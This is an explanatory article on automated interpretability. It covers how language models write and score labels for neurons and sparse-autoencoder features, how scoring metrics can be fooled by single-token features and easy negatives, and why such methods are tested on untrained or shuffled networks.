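# Automated descriptions of neurons and features, tested on untrained networks

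## How machine-written labels are made, and why they are tried on untrained networks

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another neural network in plain words. A researcher picks a small part of the network, collects passages of text that strongly activate it, and asks a capable model such as GPT-4 to write a short label for what the passages have in common. A second model then tries to predict the part's activity from the label alone, and the label is scored on how accurate the prediction is. People can do this work by hand, but even a modest-sized language model has hundreds of thousands of parts to label.

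Researchers can test whether a high score shows that a label names something the network learned by running the same procedure on a network of the same design whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are random. This second network has learned nothing, so if labels for its parts score just as well, a high score alone is not evidence of learning.

### Neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers transforms these vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output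 to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts that vector into probabilities for the next token.

A neuron is one of the intermediate values that an MLP block computes. It is a weighted sum of the block's inputs, passed through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's value at a given token is its activation, and the neuron fires where its activation is above zero. Running a long text through the network produces one activation per token for every neuron, and the labelling methods work from these activations.

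A neuron is easy to label if it fires for only one kind of thing. Many neurons don't, according to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic. One neuron in that model fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

A leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small ReLU networks on synthetic data. The idea is that a layer can represent more features (properties of the input, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, instead of its own neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features using unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active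 with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two features are active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This error is an example of interference. Interference adds little error overall when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two are then seldom active at once.

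Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, distinguish polysemanticity, a property of a single neuron, from superposition, a property of a whole layer. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as a calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can assign probability 1 to the correct token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the neuron towards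 responding to two features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right account, the thing to label is a direction, and somebody has to find the directions first. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. For an activation vector $x$ of length $n$, the version in Bricken and colleagues computes $m$ feature activations $f$ and from them a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

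$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here $W_e$ is the encoder matrix, $W_d$ the decoder matrix, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are offsets that the autoencoder learns along with them. Training minimizes, over a dataset $X$ of activation vectors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one dictionary feature and must have length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the second term without becoming any sparser, by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_d$ to match.

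Usually $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the long vector can be recovered from the short one only because most of its entries are zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature in their main dictionary of 4,096 fires on Arabic script. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that feature was active. The neuron that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Many later autoencoders replace the penalty λ with a hard limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Heap and colleagues used this type, mostly with $k$ = 32.

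The autoencoder is trained only on activations, which depend on the text as well as on the network, and its loss does not measure what the network later does with $x$. Bricken and colleagues recognized that a dictionary could in principle describe regularities of the training text that the network passes along but never uses.

### From activations to a scored label

The labelling pipeline was first used on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pipeline gave a label and a score to each of the model's 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400).

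To label a single neuron, the researchers run a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts with the highest activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on OpenAI's code, describes keeping the top five of 60,000 excerpts, each 64 tokens long. Atkinson and Feucht's seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe keeping the top twenty of 50,000. GPT-4, which acts as the explainer, receives these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, together with a few worked examples for other neurons. It returns a phrase such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

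A simulator, again GPT-4, then receives the phrase along with text that the explainer did not have. Without seeing any activations, it predicts how strongly a neuron with that label would fire on each token. Given the label about movies, it should predict high values for an actor's name in a film review and zeros throughout a recipe. If the neuron actually fires on all personal names, the simulator will fail to predict its activations on the names of politicians and footballers. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

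A neuron may be inactive on almost any random sample of text, which leaves nothing to predict, so the test set includes some excerpts chosen for high activation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the set as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

OpenAI wrote in its summary that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total, whose labels captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Lee and colleagues drew neurons at random from every layer and found that GPT-4's labels scored about 0.12 on average with a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator. OpenAI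 also reported that the method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

Even the best labels matched their neurons only loosely. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons with scores of 0.8 or more, generated sentences to test each label, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. This means the neuron fired on 64% of the strings that its label covered, and the label covered half of the strings on which the neuron fired. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero when labels were randomly paired with the wrong neurons. But when Huang and colleagues changed a neuron's value and looked for the matching change in the model's output, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

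Bills and colleagues suspected that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, they started from random directions in a layer, used the pipeline to label each one, adjusted the direction to fit its label better, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on a test with top-activating and random excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this large gain must come from the search itself, which selects directions for being easy to label.

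Sparse autoencoders find directions without optimizing the label score, and researchers applied the same pipeline to them with few changes. Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator, and showed it examples from across a feature's activation range as well as the top. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with detection and fuzzing, two tasks that need less compute, in which a judge model sorts examples into right and wrong.

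In all these versions, the score depends on every step of the process. Lee and colleagues raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 by changing only the layout of the prompt for GPT-3.5, a weaker explainer than GPT-4. With GPT-4, the layout made no significant difference. Comparing two networks is therefore fair only if the explainer, prompts, scoring model and choice of excerpts are the same for both.

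### The precedent from image recognition

The practice of testing explanation methods on random networks owes much to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. At the time, researchers often judged these maps by eye. If a network recognized a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work.

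Adebayo and colleagues argued that a saliency map that explains a network should depend on the network's weights. For example, in the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient, a basic kind of saliency map, is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. To test larger models, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random. At every stage they compared the new map with the original. They also randomized one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

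The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly did, even when no trained weights remained. An edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training, produced very similar pictures. The guided maps had looked convincing because they showed outlines, such as a bird's, that are in the photograph whatever the network does with it.

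For some other methods, the result depended on how similarity was measured. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the bird after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original maps remained high. When the comparison included the sign of each value, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so the labels no longer depended on what the images showed. They then trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training set. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

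A method that fails such a test cannot help with a task that depends on the weights, such as finding a fault in the model. Passing doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about them. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that a network's architecture shapes what it computes even before training, which matters a good deal for language models. Earlier work had found image networks with random weights useful for classification and for removing noise. An explanation that ignores the weights might therefore still contain true information about the architecture.

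By the same reasoning, a network that has learned nothing should yield worse labels. Heap and colleagues say the score should distinguish features learned in training from artifacts of the data or the architecture.

This comparison differs a little from the one for images. Adebayo and colleagues could hold a photograph fixed and check whether its map changed. With a dictionary, researchers have to train a new autoencoder on the random network's activations, and its features need not match those of the trained network one for one, so they compare the two sets of scores instead. A label that scores well on a random network can still be accurate. If a feature there fires on the word "file" and nowhere else, "the word file" is a perfectly accurate label. The test examines whether accurate labels support a claim about learning. Heap and colleagues cast doubt on that inference when they found that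 in many settings the scores were hardly lower for random networks.

### Ways to make a network untrained

"Random weights" can mean several things. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions both fresh initialization and shuffling a layer's trained weights as forms of the test. Studies of dictionary features have used these methods and others, and each preserves different properties of the trained network.

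| Procedure | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | The architecture and the scale its designers chose for the start of training | Everything that training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Resampling with matched mean and variance | The average and spread of each weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights and any unusual extreme values |
| The same resampling, with trained embeddings | Also the trained embedding and unembedding matrices | Whatever the layers between them learned |
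| Shuffling the entries of each matrix | Every individual weight value | The position of each value |
| Fresh noise in place of token embeddings | All the other trained weights | Any fixed link between a token and a vector |

The most literal untrained network is a model at initialization. Heap and colleagues could use one because the developers of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, published the weights from step 0, before any learning. But training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern, and size affects how fast activations grow along the residual stream. A difference between the trained network and its step-0 version could therefore reflect weight size alone.

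To deal with that, Heap and colleagues resampled each weight matrix, drawing new values from a Gaussian distribution with the trained matrix's mean μ and variance σ². The squared entries of a matrix with $N$ entries add up to $N(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so the resampled matrix has the same overall magnitude on average. But its entries now follow a bell curve, even if the trained ones did not.

Bricken and colleagues used shuffling, which also keeps the shape. They permuted the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, so the trained and random networks contained exactly the same numbers. Any difference between the two networks must therefore come from how training arranged those numbers. Of the procedures that randomize the layers, this one matches the trained network's weight values most closely.

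Researchers who randomize a network's weights must also decide whether to randomize its embedding table. A trained table already contains much of what a model learns about words, so a network that keeps it is untrained only from the first layer up. Heap and colleagues therefore resampled the weights both with and without the embedding table. Replacing the table removes the learned relations between tokens, but a random table still gives "file" the same vector every time the word occurs and gives "span" a different one, so later layers can tell the two apart. To remove this consistency as well, Heap and colleagues built a control that draws a new Gaussian vector for each occurrence of each token and keeps the other trained weights. They expected labels for that network to score at chance.

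## What the scoring formulas reward

Nearly every way of scoring a label compares two lists of numbers. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) by rewriting 19 earlier evaluation methods in one notation. Each list has one entry for each of $n$ inputs, which may be single tokens or whole passages. The list $a$ contains the unit's activations, and the list $c$ contains judgments of how well the label fits each input. These judgments can come from a person, a labelled dataset or a language model. The score is a formula applied to $a$ and $c$, and its value also depends on how the researchers chose the inputs.

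The network's weights affect the score only through $a$, so an untrained network can score well whenever its units respond to something a judge can recognize in the text, even if the network does nothing useful with it.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues computed the simulation score as a Pearson correlation, with $a_i$ the real activation on token $i$ and $c_i$ the simulator's prediction:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

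The Pearson correlation $r$ equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator only has to get relative strengths right. Bricken and colleagues preferred the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before applying the same formula. They also computed Pearson correlations and reached the same conclusions.

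The tests differed more in their choice of text. Bills and colleagues used a mixture of excerpts now called top-and-random sampling. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a label and sixty short examples, with a blank after each token for a predicted activation from 0 to 9. Six examples came from the top of the feature's activation range, two came from each of twelve other intervals, and ten were random. The last twenty contained the tokens that activated the feature most strongly, but in other contexts.

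### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a yes-or-no prediction is nearly as informative for dictionary features. These features are zero on almost all text, so most of their variance comes from whether they fire at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treated each label as a classifier that separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

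In detection, the judge model receives the label and five short passages in random order. It outputs 1 for each passage it classifies as matching the label and 0 for the others. A passage is positive if the feature fires on any of its tokens and negative otherwise. To compare labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 positive and 100 negative passages per feature. They took ten positives from each decile of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

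Fuzzing uses the same format, but each passage has some tokens between markers, and the judge answers 1 only if every marked token fits the label. If the label is "the tight end position in American football", a correct example has "tight end" marked, and an incorrect one might have "about" marked. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group that developed both tasks, describes taking seven activating passages from each decile. Five have markers around tokens on which the feature fires, and the other two have markers around randomly chosen tokens on which it does not.

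The simplest score is accuracy, the fraction of the judge's answers that are correct. It misleads when the classes differ in size. With fifty correctly marked passages and twenty incorrectly marked ones, a judge that always answered 1 would have an accuracy of 71%. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on the two classes, so the same judge would score 50%. The example is realistic, since EleutherAI found that its judge almost completely failed to reject the incorrectly marked passages.

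If the judge gives a probability instead of a bare yes or no, researchers can use the AUROC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher value than a random negative, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac12 P(c^+ = c^-)$$

For yes-or-no answers, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number. If the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of the positives and a fraction $f$ of the negatives, then

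$$\mathrm{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac12\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac12\,(t + 1 - f)$$

Useless labels score about 0.5 on fuzzing and detection, whereas their correlations are near 0. When Paulo and colleagues gave features random labels, the median accuracy was 0.51 on both tasks. For a dictionary trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, the proper labels had median accuracies of about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

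Paulo and colleagues also defined two scores that take less compute, both reported as AUROCs. Surprisal scoring measures how much a label raises the probability that a language model assigns to a passage, compared with the stock label "Various unrelated sentences". Embedding scoring converts the label and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the label. In a fifth method, intervention scoring, the researchers strengthen a feature while the network writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability a judge assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this measure than features with high fuzzing scores.

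Fuzzing is the closest substitute for simulation. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with simulation scores across features, compared with 0.45 for detection scores. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of how well labels described the activating tokens, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the OpenAI and EleutherAI systems as the two that dominate current practice, and puts the saving from EleutherAI's at about 150-fold.

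### Why a single-token feature scores near the maximum

The feature from the earlier example, which fires on every "file" and on nothing else, scores 1 on both detection and fuzzing if its label is "the word file" and the judge is careful. In detection, every positive passage contains "file" and no negative passage does, because any passage containing the word would activate the feature and count as positive. In fuzzing, the correct markers surround "file" and the incorrect ones surround something else. The judge can therefore accept all the positives and none of the negatives. If the judge misreads 3% of the passages in each class, both scores are 0.97.

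The simulation score takes a little more work. Let the feature fire on a fraction $p$ of tokens, with mean strength $m$ and standard deviation $s$ when it fires. The simulator predicts one fixed positive value at each "file" and zero elsewhere. Substituting these into the formula for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{(s/m)^2}{1-p}}}$$

When the feature always fires with the same strength, $s = 0$ and $r = 1$. When its strength varies by 30% around the mean and the word is rare, $r$ is about 0.96.

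A feature that depends on context is harder to label well. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer shown only cases with "don't" might write "the word stop after don't". If the two cases are equally common, this label misses half of the activations, so the detection score is 0.75 and the correlation is at most about 0.71. To do better, the explainer has to find the whole rule and the judge has to apply it to unfamiliar sentences, whereas for "file" the judge only has to look for a word.

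### What an average conceals

A dictionary usually contains both kinds of feature, and researchers often report one average for all of them. This table uses invented numbers to show how that can go wrong.

| Invented dictionary | Single-token features | Other features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an untrained network | 70%, scoring 0.90 | 30% (incoherent), scoring 0.10 | 0.66 |
| From a trained network | 30%, scoring 0.85 | 70% (contextual), scoring 0.50 | 0.605 |

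The average is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66 for the untrained network and 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.605 for the trained one. The untrained network scores higher even though its labels for everything except single tokens are close to worthless, mostly because it has more easy features. With the trained network's proportions, the untrained network's average would be 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34. If the scores in the table are held fixed, the untrained network has the higher average whenever single-token features make up more than about 63% of its dictionary.

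Medians would be worse here, at 0.90 for the untrained network and 0.50 for the trained one. A histogram would show the problem, because the untrained network's scores form two separate clusters, like those Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled transformer.

A fair comparison requires a way to identify the easy features. Heap and colleagues used token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. EleutherAI tested for them directly in dictionaries for GPT-2. It selected features with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations, then put each of those tokens into a sentence with 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature still fired. A feature that does so does not need context. EleutherAI found that these features made up a substantial part of the dictionaries for early layers, so they are common in trained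 networks too.

### Easy negatives

A label can also score well because the negative examples are too easy. In another invented case, a unit fires on texts about cricket, which make up 0.1% of a corpus. Its label, "texts about sport", fits 1% of the corpus, including all the cricket texts. In 100,000 texts, the label produces 100 true positives (TP), 900 false positives (FP), no false negatives (FN) and 99,000 true negatives (TN).

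| Metric | Formula | Value for "texts about sport" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, or AUROC with yes-or-no answers | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 0.991 |
| Pearson correlation | as above, with 0 and 1 as the values | 0.31 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.18 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.10 |

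Nine in ten texts that fit the label do not activate the unit. The balanced accuracy is still nearly perfect, because these 900 mistakes are under 1% of the 99,900 texts that do not activate the unit. A typical test may not reveal them, since a sample of 100 random negatives contains an average of 0.9 texts about sport and has a 40% chance of containing none.

Combining the two error rates differently doesn't help if the inactive passages are still chosen at random. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each label on four active and four inactive passages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of active passages that the label matches and the fraction of inactive passages that it rejects, so a label that matches every passage or none gets zero. F1 is similar but replaces the second fraction with precision, which depends on how rare the unit's activations are. If the inactive passages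 were chosen at random, the sport label would get a perfect score about 96% of the time.

If the explainer labels EleutherAI's "don't stop" feature only as "the word stop", detection with random negatives will give that label a nearly perfect score, because few random passages contain "stop" at all. Paulo and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Most of the features they studied were active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random negatives cannot show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

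Common words are an exception. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in mathematical writing and its label is "the word the". Many random passages contain "the", so the label does badly on detection. It does well on fuzzing, since the correct markers surround "the" and the incorrect ones surround other words. Paulo and colleagues recommended using both scores for this reason.

### The opposite trap

To correct this, Bricken and colleagues weighted the examples so that each counted in proportion to its frequency in ordinary text, a method they called importance scoring. Tokens from random examples got a weight of 1. Examples chosen for their activation got a weight equal to the feature's density (the fraction of tokens on which it fires) multiplied by the fraction of its firings that fall in the same activation interval.

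Densities in their dictionary were typically between one in a thousand and one in a million. At a density of one in ten thousand, each of the fifty chosen examples has a weight of at most 0.0001, while each of the ten random examples has a weight of 1. If all the examples are equally long, the fifty together have at most 0.05% of the total weight. The score depends almost entirely on the ten random examples, in which the feature hardly ever fires, so a simulator can do well by predicting zero nearly everywhere. Bricken and colleagues noted that this favours overly restrictive labels, which describe what a feature does not respond to. Even a small rate of false positives also lowers the score sharply.

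Bricken and colleagues found that many of their features had importance scores close to zero, while the neurons were less affected. They suggested that this was because neurons fire more often. On the random examples, an average of 88% of the features' activations were zero, compared with 54% of the neurons'.

Plain accuracy has a similar fault. In the cricket example, a label that fits no text is correct 99.9% of the time, which beats the 99.1% for "texts about sport".

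The weighting is statistically sound, but ten random examples contain very little information about a rare feature. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can safely oversample activating inputs if they correct for it. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), a later study with human raters, chose inputs by importance sampling and settled on 180 inputs per neuron with three raters each, at a cost of about $2.20 per neuron-label pair. The expected error in the correlation was still 20 to 25%.

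### Testing the metrics themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for metrics that avoid both problems. Their first example is an imaginary neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above all the others, giving it 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

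Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests modelled on the randomization tests for saliency maps. Both start from the correct list $c$ for a unit, with 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until the number of ones roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. They counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they passed a metric if its score fell for more than 90% of units in every test.

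The tests covered neurons and other units from image and language models in eight settings. They also covered simulated ideal units that match their concept perfectly and fire on between 0.01% and about half of the inputs. For 13 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the percentage of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
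| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| Area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |
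| Spearman correlation, uniform sampling | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Three more metrics failed when labels were removed. Two were versions of balanced accuracy and AUROC that use the unit to predict the concept, and the third was the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the concept. The results for the remaining two metrics were inconclusive.

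Most of the failures occur, as in the cricket example, because the unit rarely fires. If a perfect label fits a fraction γ of the inputs, doubling the number of inputs it marks positive creates a false-positive rate of γ/(1 − γ) and lowers balanced accuracy by γ/(2(1 − γ)). This drop is 0.056 for a unit that fires on a tenth of inputs, but 0.0005 for one that fires on a thousandth. F1 falls by a third in both cases. The Pearson correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.15 for the rarer unit under uniform sampling and by 0.0002 under top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neurons whose labels had very high simulation scores.

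A further experiment tested whether each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, Pearson correlation with uniform sampling averaged 0.88, AUROC 0.77, and top-and-random Pearson correlation 0.66. Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but adding a constant to every activation reduced its performance almost to zero on one model, even though a network's next layer could easily cancel out the constant.

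These results count against most commonly used scores. Detection accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, and Bills and colleagues used the top-and-random Pearson correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues put the Spearman score of Bricken and colleagues in the same top-and-random group. This grouping is a little harsh, because Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, and left out the out-of-context examples that made up a third of the original test.

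Oikarinen and colleagues say that a good metric must pass both tests, but that passing them doesn't guarantee a metric is good. A better metric also wouldn't remove the advantage of single-token features, because the label "the word file" already has a precision, F1 and IoU of 1. A stricter metric would mainly lower the scores of contextual features with overly broad labels. If it cut the contextual features in the invented trained dictionary from 0.50 to 0.40, that dictionary's average would drop to 0.535. The scores of single-token features in the untrained dictionary wouldn't change, so the untrained dictionary's lead could grow.

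### Harder negatives

Another approach is to keep the metric and choose better negatives. With 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the label "the word stop" for the "don't stop" feature has an accuracy close to 1. If 50 of the negatives contain "stop" in other contexts, the judge wrongly accepts them all, and the accuracy drops to 0.75.

The twenty out-of-context examples in the test by Bricken and colleagues check whether a label describes the context as well as the token. A feature that fires on one token in every context passes easily, because it also fires in the new contexts, as its label predicts.

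EleutherAI looked for difficult negatives among texts that activate similar features, defined as those whose directions in the dictionary have a high cosine similarity. A large dictionary may have several features for closely related contexts, and a precise label should distinguish between them. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of labels could not do this. Similar features often fire on the same text, however, so a supposed negative may turn out to be positive. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and put its results in an appendix.

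In EleutherAI's generation scoring, a language model uses the label to write ten passages that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. For a significant fraction of labels, no passage activated the feature, either because the label left out essential context or because the model wrote poor examples. Generation scoring tests precision more than recall. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop after don't" could still score ten out of ten.

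### Scoring without written labels

All these scores depend on both how coherent a unit is and how well the explainer described it. A low score could mean that the unit responds to unrelated inputs or that the explainer missed a clear pattern. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the explainer and scored units directly from examples.

Their main method, intruder detection, gives the judge five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. The four have markers around the activating tokens. The intruder comes from text that activates other features and has markers around a similar number of random tokens. The judge has to pick out the intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the ten deciles of activation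 strength.

Paulo and Belrose tried this on dictionaries for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features were usually lower than the human scores but correlated with them (Spearman 0.85). Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge, did much worse, averaging 27%, not far above chance.

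A faster variant, example embedding scoring, needs no large model. A network with 22 million parameters converts each passage to a vector. For a new activating passage, the researchers compute its average cosine similarity to known activating passages minus its average similarity to non-activating ones. They do the same for a new non-activating passage with the classes reversed, and use the differences to calculate an AUROC. Most results were close to 0.5, and the highest decile reached only 0.64 to 0.70. The correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48. Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor performance mainly to the embedding model, which represents the passage as a whole and gives little weight to the marked token.

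Intruder detection still favours single-token features. If a feature fires only on "file", four of the passages have "file" between the markers and the fifth has some other word, so finding the intruder doesn't require understanding the text. Embedding scores should favour single-token features much less, since passages that share only the word "file" can be about anything.

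## A one-layer transformer with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues were the first to compare dictionary features from a trained and a randomized language model. They wanted to know whether their features described the model or only its training text, so they repeated their analysis on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. They also examined how each feature affects the network's output, which the autoencoder has no information about during training.

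The main text of their paper has a single paragraph on the shuffled network. Most of the results are in an appendix, and one of them was the opposite of what they expected.

### The set-up

The trained network has a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, then shuffled the weights of a copy to make the random network. They compared features from the random network with the features in their main dictionary for the trained network and with the trained network's neurons. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary, they left out 168 that never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

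Claude 2 wrote each label from 49 examples. Ten came from the top of the unit's activation range, two from each of twelve other intervals, and five were random. The other ten contained the unit's top tokens in different contexts, to show whether context mattered. For a feature that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, these would contain "the" in other kinds of writing. The prompt also listed the tokens that the unit most promotes and most suppresses in the network's output. In a new conversation, Claude 2 received only the label and sixty new examples of nine tokens each, and predicted all 540 activations. When it predicted the same value everywhere, the correlation was undefined and the researchers recorded a zero.

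The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens are noise in a shuffled network. If they affected the activation scores at all, they should have made that network's labels worse.

For the human ratings, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, scored units without knowing which group they came from. Jermyn formed an interpretation of each unit and then rated samples from different parts of its activation range against this rubric:

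| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the unit fires strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens that the unit promotes in the output | 0–3 |
| Promoted tokens that don't fit have clearly different effect sizes from those that do | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

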